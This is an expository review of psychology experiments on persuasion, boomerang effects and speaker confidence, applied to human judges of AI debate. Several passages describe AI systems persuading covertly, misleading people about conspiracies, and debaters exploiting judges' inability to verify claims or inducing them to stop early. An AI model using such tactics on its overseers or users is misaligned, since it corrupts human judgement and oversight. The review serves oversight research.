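Surprise can make a speaker more persuasive. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a convicted mobster who argued for giving law enforcement more power was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor who argued the same. Nemecek wanted to know whether surprise explained the apparent effects of distance. In a pilot test, he asked students how many chapel services a week their college should require, and how they thought various other people would answer, from the dean of students to a known opponent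 of organized religion. He then varied speakers and messages for 183 students so that distance could change while surprise stayed the same, and vice versa. Distance had an effect of its own, though he had expected none.

In AI debate, surprise should matter less. A judge who knows that each debater has an assigned answer expects it to defend that answer.

Cohen's experiment suggests that distance can matter a great deal and credibility hardly at all. He invented a drama club with five members and introduced them to his participants through written sketches and videotaped self-descriptions. Each member then described the other four, which made 20 messages. After each one, participants rated both the speaker and the person described. On average, their opinion of the person described changed by

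Δa = 0.4(m − a)

so they closed about 40 percent of the gap, whether it was small or large. Their opinion of the speaker made no consistent difference. They also didn't punish speakers for disagreeing with them. What they thought of a speaker afterward depended on whether the speaker had been kind or harsh about other people, and not on whether they shared the speaker's view.

Cohen found almost no boomerang. The clearest exception was a group of only four people with very negative opinions, who became more negative after hearing a neutral message from a speaker they strongly disliked. Participants had little reason to defend their opinions, which were all new and about people who didn't exist. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how committed partisans react, but a fairly good match for the judges in the science fiction debates.

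Cohen noted that earlier experiments had usually found no boomerang, but that another psychologist, A. R. Cohen, had observed one in 1962 when the source had very little credibility. He suggested that it matters why a speaker lacks credibility. Listeners may ignore a speaker they consider incompetent, but if they consider the speaker untrustworthy, they may suspect a hidden motive and move away from the speaker's position. Debaters fit the second description better, because the judge knows that both have read the material and that one of them is arguing for a wrong answer. Cohen's own experiment doesn't test this idea well, because he measured how much people liked the speakers, and people can dislike someone without suspecting them of deceit.

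### Exchanging opinions with strangers

In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016), Takács, Flache and Mäs tested the boomerang effect more directly. Many simulations of political polarization, including Jager and Amblard's, assume that people move away from those they disagree with. Takács and colleagues thought that earlier experiments had not tested this assumption properly. In some, people learned the views of an opposing group and of more extreme members of their own group at the same time, so no one could tell which group had changed their opinions.

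In Study 1, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. The researchers chose issues with no objectively correct number, on which people differed widely. A screen then showed each student one other person's opinion on one issue, with no name, group or argument attached. The student rated how much they would probably like that person and gave their own opinion again. Each student did this seven to nine times, with a new person and issue each time, and the analysis covered 617 exchanges.

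The researchers fitted this equation to the results, where d is the distance between the two opinions:

Δ = −4.35 + 0.34d − 0.0009d²

For each extra point of distance, students moved about a third of a point further toward the other person. The squared term, which measures curvature, would have to be clearly negative for an inverted U, but it was too small to distinguish from zero. A cubic term, which would allow the curve to dip below zero at great distances, did not improve the fit either. According to the equation, students 20 points away from the other person moved about 2 points toward them, those 50 points away about 10, and those 80 points away about 17.

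Some students did move away, but mainly when the other person's opinion was very close to their own, which is the opposite of what social judgment theory predicts. Part of the reason is that someone who already agrees exactly with another person can't move any closer, so any change counts as moving away. Takács and colleagues also considered that people may like to be a little different from others.

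The study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing anyone else's opinion, which is a weakness. Some of the movement toward distant opinions may have come from students whose first answers happened to be more extreme than their real views. Random error of that kind could hide a small boomerang effect, but it would have to be very large to turn a substantial one into an average move of 17 points toward the distant opinions.

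Study 2 tested whether people's opinions move away from those of someone they dislike. One hundred students in groups of ten exchanged opinions with real but anonymous partners in 850 interactions. In about half of these, the researchers tried to make the partner less likable. Students saw on screen if their partner had a different field of study, had betrayed them in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player can gain at the other's expense) or had chosen to send them a stigmatizing message. Students first saw only their partner's opinion, and then the two exchanged persuasive messages.

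| | Moved toward partner | Didn't move | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary partner, opinion only | 34.7% | 57.9% | 7.4% |
| Less likable partner, opinion only | 33.0% | 58.3% | 8.7% |
| Ordinary partner, after messages | 54.2% | 38.2% | 7.6% |
| Less likable partner, after messages | 53.8% | 36.8% | 9.4% |

Making partners less likable had no detectable effect on how many people moved away. Arguments greatly increased the share of people who moved toward their partner but barely changed the share who moved away (last column). That share should have grown if arguing provoked resistance in a sizable minority.

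The attempt to create dislike had little effect, though. Average liking fell only from 60 to 57 on a 100-point scale, so the average participant still felt mildly positive about a partner who had supposedly wronged them. Takács and colleagues admit that it isn't clear whether anyone felt real dislike.

Study 2 also produced the only sign of a curve. With ordinary partners, the squared term was negative and statistically significant, as an inverted U would require. But the fitted curve neither turns down nor falls below zero at large distances. It levels off in the middle and then rises again, giving a move of about 6 points toward a partner 30 points away, 7 points at a distance of 50 and 11 points at a distance of 70.

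Random drift seems to have been modest in this study. In the quarter of exchanges where the partners were closest, 75 percent of students gave exactly the same answer the second time, far more than careless answering would produce.

These results may not fully apply to debate. The students probably assumed that the others were students like themselves, and they met one person at a time, with no mention of opposing groups. The issues also had no correct answers, and Takács and colleagues say they can't exclude a boomerang on questions that do. However, they cite an experiment by Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2013) in which people guessed the answers to factual questions, and the effect of distance was also linear.

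### Evidence against people's political views

In their three experiments, Guess and Coppock used longer messages and more divisive subjects. They measured people's views in advance, then gave supporters and opponents of a policy the same information, so the distance between message and listener depended on the listener's views.

The first experiment, on gun control, took place in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. One group saw graphs suggesting that gun control reduces deaths and assaults, another saw graphs suggesting the opposite, and a control group saw neither. Among people who already supported stricter laws, 93 percent of the control group still supported them at the end, compared with about 85 percent of those who saw the evidence against gun control. A boomerang effect would have raised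 support or left it near 93 percent. Among opponents of stricter laws, the evidence for gun control raised support by 2 or 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

Guess and Coppock did not plan their analysis of that question in advance. Their planned measure, a combined score for four specific gun policies, hardly moved in any group, so it gives no evidence of a boomerang and little evidence of persuasion. They suggest that people's views may have been hard to change during a national argument.

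The second experiment produced larger effects. About 1,170 people each watched two videos about the minimum wage. The videos were both in favor of raising it, both against, one of each, or both neutral and about legal requirements. Opponents who watched two videos in favor wanted a minimum wage roughly $1.20 an hour higher than opponents who watched the neutral ones. Supporters who watched two videos against wanted one roughly $1.20 lower than supporters who watched the neutral ones. Both groups therefore moved toward the speakers they disagreed with. However, opinions were more spread out in one of the mixed conditions than in the neutral one. This could mean that a few people moved away from a speaker they disagreed with, or only that some people changed their minds more than others.

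The third experiment revisited one of the best-known results in this field. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave all their students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime, then relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. Supporters reported becoming more supportive, and opponents reported becoming more opposed. Guess and Coppock obtained the original materials, updated them and added other combinations of evidence. Some people read two studies finding deterrence, some read two finding the opposite, and others read something in between.

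Among the 683 participants, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both shifted their beliefs toward the evidence. Going from two studies against deterrence to two in favor raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale in both groups. Support for the death penalty itself changed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.22 among opponents.

The attitude question wasn't a very sensitive test of a boomerang among opponents. Those who read one study on each side averaged about 1.8 on a scale that starts at 1, so evidence in favor of the death penalty could hardly have pushed them lower. The same group averaged about 2.5 on the deterrence question, which left more room for a drop, yet answers to that question moved further toward the evidence. Answering it is also closer to a debate judge's task, which is to decide whether a claim is true, not what the government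 should do.

Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock checked 24 times for an effect in the wrong direction and found one. On the planned gun policy score, supporters who saw evidence against gun control ended up very slightly more favorable to it, by much less than the margin of error. Guess and Coppock also looked for backlash with a statistical model that took account of everything they had measured about each person. The model estimated an effect in the right direction for 93 percent of people for information in favor of a policy, and for 77 percent for information against. None of the estimates in the wrong direction was clearly different from zero. In the two experiments with a follow-up at least ten days later, the effects had shrunk somewhat but had not reversed.

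Research on factual corrections has a similar history. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had people read mock news articles containing false claims, including one about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and found that a correction could strengthen the false belief, which they called a backfire effect. According to Guess and Coppock, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later ran 36 versions of the experiment on a range of issues and found a backfire in only one. If corrections had no effect, chance would produce about one such result in 36 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold.

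At least one boomerang effect has held up when retested. Guess and Coppock also cite a 2014 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were wary of vaccination less likely to say they would get vaccinated. Nyhan and Reifler found the same effect in 2015. In 2016, Jack Zhou reported boomerangs among Republicans who read messages about climate change. The vaccine result is stronger evidence because it has been repeated, but it concerns people's intentions. People can accept a correction and still find another reason not to act on it, while a debate judge only has to say which answer is right.

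### Whether the listeners cared enough

Defenders of social judgment theory usually answer results like these with an argument Sherif made in *On the Relevance of Social Psychology*. He argued that the contradictory findings on distance make sense once researchers account for the situation, especially how ego-involving the topic is, but also the communicator and the number of answers people can choose from. On this view, laboratory experiments tend to find a straight-line relationship between distance and opinion change because they ask people about things they don't much care about.

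Cohen's formula for the boomerang curve shows why this reply is hard to refute. In the formula, β is the distance at which persuasion turns into a boomerang, and greater involvement should make it smaller. As β becomes very large, the fraction (β² − d²) / (β² + 1) approaches 1, and the formula becomes Δ = αd, the proportional curve. A defender can therefore explain any straight line as a boomerang curve whose β was too large for the experiment to reach. This is a reasonable explanation of Cohen's drama club results, but testing it as a general defense requires an independent measure of involvement.

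Some of the experiments come close to testing people who care strongly about the issue. Takács and colleagues asked students how important each issue was to them, and importance made no significant difference to how far their opinions moved. Guess and Coppock ran an experiment on gun control in the weeks after the Orlando shooting, when the subject was certainly not trivial. They also divided their participants by how extreme their views were and how important they considered the issue, and found no backlash in any group. The prohibition study went furthest in recruiting involved people, and its temperance campaigners were no more likely than moderates to move away from the position of the talk against prohibition.

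The reply is still somewhat persuasive. People can call an issue important without building their lives around it, and neither Takács and colleagues nor Guess and Coppock measured latitudes of rejection. Guess and Coppock accept that people who calmly read a summary of a study might react differently if they were arguing with an opponent. They also speculate that evidence could push people's views further apart where the two sides routinely insult each other, which concerns hostility as much as distance.

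The evidence applies better to most debate judges than to Sherif's ideal case. A judge watches an argument without having to defend a side, and often has no stake in the answer. For such judges, the experiments suggest that a distant position will at worst persuade less than a closer one. The effect on judges with a long-standing commitment, such as some of the skeptics in the COVID-19 debates, is uncertain. To test it, researchers would need to measure each judge's latitudes beforehand and compare judges who hear the honest debater alone with similar judges who hear nothing. Judges who start by giving the correct answer a 30 percent chance would be more informative than those who start at 3 percent, because their confidence in it has room to fall.

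## Experiments on hostile and emotional argument

Guess and Coppock found no backlash against calm summaries of research, but they suspected that insults might produce one. Social judgment theory can't explain such an effect, because an insult doesn't change the distance between the speaker's position and the listener's. The usual explanation is reactance, the resistance people feel when someone pressures them or tells them what to think.

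### From felt pressure to reversal

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. It describes how listeners react when a speaker threatens a freedom they believe they have, such as making up their own minds about a claim. For example, a debater might tell a judge that no reasonable person could vote the other way. Listeners get angry, look for flaws in what the speaker said, and try to win the freedom back. Brehm expected a stronger reaction when the freedom matters more to the listener and when the threat is greater. Listeners can restore their freedom by ignoring the message or deciding that the speaker is a fool, which leaves their opinion roughly where it was. They can also adopt the view that the speaker attacked, which is called a boomerang effect.

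In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed the "intertwined model," in which anger and counterarguing are so mixed together that researchers should treat them as a single reaction. Sang-Yeon Kim, Timothy Levine and Mike Allen (2017) used this model to explain both ordinary resistance and boomerangs. If the same process produces both, a boomerang differs from ordinary resistance only in strength.

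A simple sum shows where one turns into the other. Let e be how far the speaker's arguments would move a listener who felt no pressure, and r how far reactance pushes the listener back. The change in the listener's view is then

Δ = e − r

and a boomerang occurs when r is larger than e. Take a judge who gives the correct answer a 40 percent chance:

| The honest debater's speech | e | r | Judge ends at |
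|---|---|---|---|
| Strong case, no pressure | 20 | 0 | 60% |
| Strong case, some pressure | 20 | 15 | 45% |
| Strong case, heavy pressure | 20 | 25 | 35% |
| Weak case, some pressure | 5 | 15 | 30% |

Some pressure only weakens the effect of a strong case but reverses the effect of a weak one. This fits what Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley wrote in 1953, that boomerangs were more likely when weak arguments came from a source the audience disliked. The sum is a simplification, since an angry judge may also read the evidence less fairly, so that e shrinks as r grows.

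Few experiments on hostile language have included both a group that reads a civil version of the argument and a group that reads nothing relevant. Researchers need both comparison groups to tell resistance from a boomerang.

### A test designed to produce a backfire

In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge showed students impassioned arguments by interest groups about affirmative action and gun control. Many students who already had strong views ended up with stronger ones. Taber and Lodge attributed this to motivated reasoning, in which people process information in ways that protect their existing beliefs. They thought this happened only when people had strong attitudes and the material was heated. By that standard, most experiments that found no backfire were unfair tests, because they used calm texts on subjects many participants hardly cared about.

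Yamil Velez trained in Taber and Lodge's department at Stony Brook University. In his 2026 essay *The Fairest Test*, he recalls that his later research kept showing people's beliefs moving toward the evidence, and that this felt disloyal. To give his teachers' theory the best chance he could, he wanted to ask each participant what they cared about and then attack that. This was impractical until language models could write a separate argument for each participant.

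Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, ran five experiments of this kind with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and its immediate successors. Participants named a political issue they cared deeply about and stated their position on it. The model turned each answer into a statement that the participant could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and then wrote arguments about it. The answers covered 66 topics. Just under half of the answers were about abortion, health care, guns, immigration or climate change, and the rest included topics such as veterans' affairs and police reform.

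Velez and Liu used people's own causes, stated in their own words, which goes a long way toward answering the complaint that laboratory participants don't care enough. In the second experiment, 76 percent of people said they had held their view for more than four years, and about 81 percent rated its strength exactly the same a week later. For an issue they followed but had no strong opinion about, only 44 percent did. Velez and Liu didn't measure latitudes of rejection, so a defender of social judgment theory could still object.

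### Civil arguments soften even deep convictions

The first experiment used one-sentence arguments in a neutral tone. Each of 1,782 people read four arguments for their view, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts on every one. Velez and Liu asked some participants to judge the arguments fairly and encouraged others to stay consistent with their existing beliefs. Attitude strength, or how much people agreed with their own statement, differed by less than 0.03 points between the groups. Certainty hardly changed either. The only clear difference was a drop of 0.88 points on a 100-point scale among people who read arguments on both sides after being encouraged to stay consistent.

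Participants argued back more when the arguments opposed their view. About 9 percent of their comments dismissed or disparaged the argument when all four arguments supported their view, compared with 25 percent when all four opposed it. Counterarguing is half of the reaction in the intertwined model, but participants' opinions did not harden here, so counterarguing does not by itself show a boomerang effect.

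The second experiment put a week between the first measurement and the arguments, so that people would feel less bound to repeat their earlier answers. Attitude strength again did not change. Among participants asked to be accurate, those who read opposing or mixed arguments were slightly less certain afterward than those who read only supportive ones, by 0.17 or 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. Neither experiment had a group that read something irrelevant, so the difference could have arisen because the supportive arguments raised certainty. But Velez and Liu checked the changes over time and found that the readers of opposing arguments had moderated.

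The third experiment had 2,000 participants and a proper control group, which read an unrelated, news-like text of about the same length. The others read a response from a model instructed to write a "paragraph-long passionate rebuttal" of their view. Their attitude strength was 0.51 points lower than the control group's on the seven-point scale, a large effect for a single paragraph. Their certainty did not change. Attitudes weakened more among people who knew more about politics, although theories of motivated reasoning predict the opposite.

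Two limitations make this result a little less impressive. About two-thirds of the control group gave the highest possible rating. Ratings at the maximum could not rise even if the rebuttal hardened someone's view, so the average may exaggerate the softening. The rebuttals also varied in how passionate they were. One opponent of most abortions got a reply that opened with "I vehemently disagree," while the reply to someone worried about gun control began by granting that the issue was important. The replies expressed firm disagreement, sometimes with feeling, but contained no deliberate insults.

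### Vitriolic arguments

The fourth experiment introduced insults. Velez and Liu told the model to write an "emotionally charged" counterargument that "directly attacks what the person said." The model told a participant who wanted free public college that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts."

They also replaced their measures, because nearly everyone already scored at the top of the old ones. The new attitude defense scale measured how ready people were to defend their position in situations such as a live interview or a campus speech. The attitude extremity scale measured what they would endure for it, such as losing a friend, going to jail or risking physical harm. Both ran from 1 to 7. About 13 percent of people reached the top of the defense scale and fewer than 1 percent reached the top of the extremity scale, which left room to detect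 a boomerang effect.

The effect appeared in a sample of 2,017 participants. Those who read the hostile argument scored 0.19 points higher on defense and 0.18 higher on extremity than those who read an unrelated text. A fifth experiment, with 1,922 people, repeated this comparison and added a group that read a civil counterargument. All the effects below are differences from the group that read an unrelated text.

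| Argument | Attitude defense | Attitude extremity |
|---|---|---|
| Vitriolic, Experiment 4 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Vitriolic, Experiment 5 | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.20 |
| Civil, Experiment 5 | −0.22 | +0.09 (not significant) |

The fifth experiment is the most useful for separating the effect of tone from that of distance. The civil and hostile counterarguments both opposed the participant's view, and even the civil ones tended to declare strong disagreement, so the two differed mainly in hostility. The hostile version again made participants' views more extreme, by almost the same amount as before. This boomerang effect has therefore been replicated, while most others have not.

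On the defense scores, however, the civil argument made people less willing to defend their view, while the hostile one left their willingness unchanged. In terms of the sum above, r roughly equaled e, so the hostility roughly canceled the argument's persuasive effect but didn't push people past their starting point. The increase in defense from the fourth experiment didn't recur.

Velez and Liu's fifth experiment gives good evidence that hostile arguments raised extremity, but only weak evidence that civil ones don't. Extremity also rose slightly with the civil argument, and the gap between the two versions, 0.11 points, is smaller than the margin of error on either of them (about 0.14). Their conclusion that vitriolic arguments were "uniquely polarizing" is therefore too strong for extremity. The evidence that tone mattered is stronger on the defense scale, where the gap was 0.20.

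All these effects are small on a seven-point scale. Velez and Liu compare them with the gap between people who know a lot about politics and people who know little. In the fourth experiment, the rise in defense was about 17 percent of that gap, and the rise in extremity was 56 percent.

### Willingness to fight is not belief

Neither of the new scales measures whether people think a claim is true, which is what a debate judge decides. A supporter of free college who reads that the idea is absurd and too expensive may become more willing to lose a friend over it because they feel insulted, but also a little less sure that the country can afford it. The third experiment's measure, agreement with one's own statement, is closer to a judge's verdict, but Velez and Liu didn't use it as an outcome in the two experiments with hostile arguments. Their work therefore doesn't show whether vitriol makes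 people more convinced that they are right.

Even that measure would have been quite different from a factual judgment, because most participants named policies they favored, and a person can be passionate about a policy without thinking that any particular fact settles it.

The experiments also do not establish the cause. Reactance would explain the results, but Velez and Liu report only people's willingness to defend a view and to suffer for it, not their anger or felt pressure. They suggest a tit-for-tat process, in which people answer aggression with aggression and hold their views more firmly as the quarrel escalates. This would produce much the same behavior without any threat to the listener's freedom. A speaker who is pushy but perfectly polite would help distinguish the two explanations, because reactance theory predicts that such a speaker will fail to persuade, while a tit-for-tat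 listener would have no reason to retaliate.

It is also unclear which feature of the hostile paragraphs caused their effect. They contained more moralizing and emotional words, such as "reprehensible," "callous" and "audacity," than the civil ones. They also contained rhetorical questions, accusations that the reader was selfish or reckless, and a tone of complete certainty. An experimenter could test these features separately by adding them one at a time to the same civil paragraph.

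### A polite chatbot with the wrong values

If insults can provoke a boomerang, appeals to values the listener doesn't share might too. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) believe they found this in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They asked 336 Americans how much the government should spend on defense, on a scale from 1 (decrease substantially) to 8 (increase substantially). Participants then exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot and answered again. One chatbot argued for cuts and another for increases, both with appeals to sensible budgeting, and a third stayed neutral. Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives hardened their views in response to the chatbot arguing for cuts, as did over half of liberals in response to the one arguing for increases.

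The neutral chatbot provides a control group for checking these figures. The last two rows add up the results for conservatives, moderates and liberals.

| Group and chatbot | Moved away from the chatbot's position | Moved in the same direction after the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, chatbot for cuts | 12 of 35 (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Liberals, chatbot for increases | 7 of 62 (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |
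| Everyone, chatbot for cuts | 20 of 99 (20%) | 24 of 122 (20%) |
| Everyone, chatbot for increases | 17 of 115 (15%) | 17 of 122 (14%) |

The backfire mostly disappears. The excess among conservatives is three people, which could easily be chance, and there is none among liberals. The "over half of liberals" are 32 people who gave the same rating before and after. Wise and colleagues counted them as backfires because of how these participants argued, but an unchanged rating is not a boomerang effect. One participant told the chatbot it was totally wrong and said afterward that the discussion had "crystalized" his or her thinking, which may well be true.

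The scale could have hidden some hardening, since 46 of those 62 liberals started at 3 or below and many had no room to go lower. Another 178 recruits did not finish, some because of connection errors, and if the most irritated people left early, the remaining sample would look more patient than the full group was. These are reasons to call the result inconclusive. On average, people who talked to the chatbot that argued for increases still ended up favoring defense spending by 0.43 points more than the neutral group.

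The chatbots in this study were also never rude. Any hostility came from the users. One conservative swore at the chatbot three times, and it replied with a courteous paragraph about school funding. The study therefore tests how people react to opposed values expressed in a friendly tone, and finds at most a weak reaction.

### AI that persuades openly

Larger experiments from 2026 tested AI systems that tried hard to change people's minds without insulting them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for weeks. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with the AI raised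 agreement by about 14 points, and one with a debater raised it by about 8.

The AI did especially well with people who disagreed. Of those who opposed the proposal at the start, 48 percent supported it at the end, against 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead over humans also varied with people's starting views, from 8.7 points among people with fairly negative views to 3.7 among those with fairly positive ones, who had less room to move. If determined persuasion commonly provoked a boomerang effect, it should have shown up among the opponents, but the AI had its largest advantage with them.

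The AI's style helps to explain this. Hackenburg and colleagues told it to rely on information, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to a human's message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. It also used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and differences in such wording didn't account for its advantage. In this setting, its persuasiveness came from the amount of material and owed little to intense language. However, participants were poor at telling which claims were accurate, so the same style would also help a dishonest debater who had no opponent to correct it.

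The effects faded but did not reverse. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In a later study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation shifted it by the equivalent of 21 points.

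A simple version of reactance theory predicts the reverse, that hidden persuasion should work better, because people can't resent pressure they don't notice. But people in the open conversation probably read far more argument, because that conversation was entirely about the topic, while the hidden arguments came up only when users happened to raise it. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the persuasion. The experiment does show that obvious persuasion by a machine can change people's views a lot.

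Debate judges always know that the debaters are trying to persuade them, and this knowledge seems to make persuasion less effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants, before the chat, saw a card stating that the chatbot intended to persuade them and showing its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues, by at least 2 points on each. This is evidence of resistance, but it gives no sign of a boomerang effect.

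Most of this research concerns policies, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied belief in factual claims in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued either for or against it. On average, participants moved toward the AI's position in both cases. The AI was about as good at misleading people as at informing them, which is a serious problem for consultancy. Because participants started out uncertain, the result is weak evidence about committed believers.

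Confidence also tends to drop when people argue with an AI about politics. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI discussed housing, immigration and economic policy with people and tried either to strengthen or to weaken their stated views. The conversations lowered people's confidence in those views for up to 21 days, and the experimenters found no evidence of strengthening.

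### Which wording reverses persuasion

In these experiments, vitriol that attacks readers for a deeply held view is the only kind of wording that has reversed persuasion more than once. The reversal recurred in what readers would sacrifice for the view. On their willingness to defend it, the same vitriol reversed persuasion in one experiment but only canceled the argument's effect in the next. Announcing an intention to persuade has weakened persuasion without reversing it. Emotional disagreement without personal attack neither weakened nor reversed persuasion in the one large test of it, and appeals to opposed values haven't clearly done either.

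A boomerang should be less likely in an AI debate than in the experiments with vitriolic arguments. Velez and Liu's model attacked the reader, whereas a debater would normally attack the other debater. A judge who favors the opponent's answer might still take an insult personally, especially if the debater calls the answer itself stupid and not just the argument for it. The hostile paragraphs also contained little evidence, so e in the sum above was small, and it took little reactance to cancel or outweigh it. A debater with verified quotations has more persuasive effect to lose by being rude, but would have to be much ruder before the judge moved away from its answer.

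Rahman and colleagues asked their debaters for a scholarly, assertive tone, which is much closer to the civil arguments that weakened people's deepest political convictions than to the arguments that strengthened them.

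## What a judge infers from a debater's certainty

A debater that says it is certain is making a claim about how much it knows, which the judge can compare with what emerges later. A debater that overstates its case may therefore lose credibility, and perhaps the verdict, even if its assertive tone doesn't offend the judge.

### Why people believe confident speakers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. The first adviser's estimates were reasonably accurate and the second's were overconfident. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both advisers always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points. If the first adviser gave a stock a 65 percent chance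 of rising, the second gave it 80 percent. Both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks.

In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The advisers' confidence even influenced how many correct predictions students thought each had made. Price and Stone concluded that people use a "confidence heuristic," assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Another, less worrying explanation is that the overconfident adviser's forecasts looked better most of the time, because both advisers were usually right and, when a stock rose, 80 percent looked like a better forecast than 65 percent.

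A debater's certainty is good evidence if debaters are more certain when they are right. Suppose a judge expects debaters to claim certainty 90 percent of the time when their answer is correct and 30 percent of the time when it is wrong. Debaters are then three times as likely to claim certainty when they are right. A judge who gave the answer a 40 percent chance of being correct should raise that to 67 percent after hearing the claim, before hearing any other evidence. But if debaters claim certainty equally often whether they are right or wrong, the claim is not evidence and the judge should stay at 40 percent.

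### What happens after a mistake

People revise their view of a confident speaker who makes a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people evaluate two witnesses to a car accident. At first the confident witness seemed more credible. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, participants then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day. After that, the unconfident witness seemed more credible.

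Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, ran two online experiments that used similar stories. Two witnesses disagreed about which car had caused an accident, but both identified the same man as a passenger. Both were sure of everything they said, except that one was unsure about the passenger. Participants said whose testimony they believed, learned whether the witnesses had identified the right man, and answered again. They then learned how good the witnesses' evidence was and answered a third time.

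In the first experiment, with 108 participants, both witnesses identified the wrong man, understandably, because the real passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver. In the second, with 109 participants, both identified the right man, but security footage showed that they couldn't have seen his face. The table gives the share of participants who believed the confident witness.

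| What participants knew | Wrong man, good evidence | Right man, poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the testimony | 63% | 65% |
| Also whether the witnesses were right | 22% | 74% |
| Also how good their evidence was | 63% | 49% |

The passenger's identity was irrelevant to who caused the accident, yet the mistake made most participants side with the other witness. A debater whose main answer is correct could lose in the same way by overstating a minor point, such as how many decades antibody production can last.

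The second experiment is more troubling for an honest debater, because the confident witness lost support despite being right. Even if an opponent can't refute a correct answer, it can show that the honest debater's evidence doesn't justify its certainty. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, likewise concluded that credibility depends on whether speakers were justified in their beliefs.

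People may need to concentrate to make this correction. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a paper on how preschoolers decide whom to trust, describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other only when she was right. Adults later trusted the second witness more, but those who had to do another mental task at the same time relied on the first, as five- and six-year-olds did. A judge struggling to follow a long technical debate may do the same.

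### Lower credibility doesn't always mean less influence

Sah and colleagues measured what people thought of an adviser and how far they followed the advice. In their first study, 184 people estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each estimate, they got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and they could revise their answer. Confident advisers were 95 percent sure on average, and unconfident ones 30 percent. For the first five photographs, some advisers were always right and others always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

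Confident advisers were rated more credible on average than unconfident ones when they were accurate (4.00 versus 3.67), but less credible when they were inaccurate (2.23 versus 2.84). Confidence had no detectable effect on how far people followed the advice. On average, participants moved 84 percent of the way to an accurate adviser's estimate and 54 percent of the way to an inaccurate one's.

The witness experiments and this one may have had different results because only some participants had an alternative source. Pozzi and Mazzarella's participants could switch to a rival witness. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, each participant had only one adviser, who had seen a better photograph than they had, so even a discredited adviser might have seemed worth listening to. Debate judges are more like Pozzi and Mazzarella's participants, since they can choose the rival speaker's answer.

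A second study, with 377 participants, varied how easily people could check the advice. Some learned for free whether the adviser was right, some never learned, and others could find out by giving up a ticket in a cash lottery. Among those who never learned, participants with a confident adviser moved 93 percent of the way to the adviser's estimate, compared with 60 percent for those with an unconfident one. The adviser's accuracy made no difference, because these participants could not judge it.

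People who had to pay for feedback also followed confident advisers more, moving 77 percent of the way toward their advice, compared with 54 percent for unconfident advisers. The advisers' confidence discouraged people from buying feedback that could have shown it was unwarranted. Only 35 percent of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53 percent of those with an unconfident one.

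Michael and colleagues' scoring rule slightly penalizes the judge for each extra round of debate, so a debater that sounds certain might persuade the judge to stop before the opponent exposes an overstatement.

### Why a weak argument can backfire

Judges also draw conclusions from what a debater leaves out. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found that people sometimes believe a prediction less after reading weak evidence for it, and named this the weak evidence effect. Brown University (2011), where they worked, described this reaction as "defying logic."

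*Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, quotes a question in which participants estimated the chance that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit for such cars gave lower estimates than those who hadn't. Yet other people who saw the statement about the credit by itself rated it as evidence for the prediction.

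A commenter in the same thread objected that this reaction can be logical, because a careful reasoner also asks why someone chose to report that evidence. If an advocate for electric cars mentions only a $250 credit, there probably isn't a $10,000 one.

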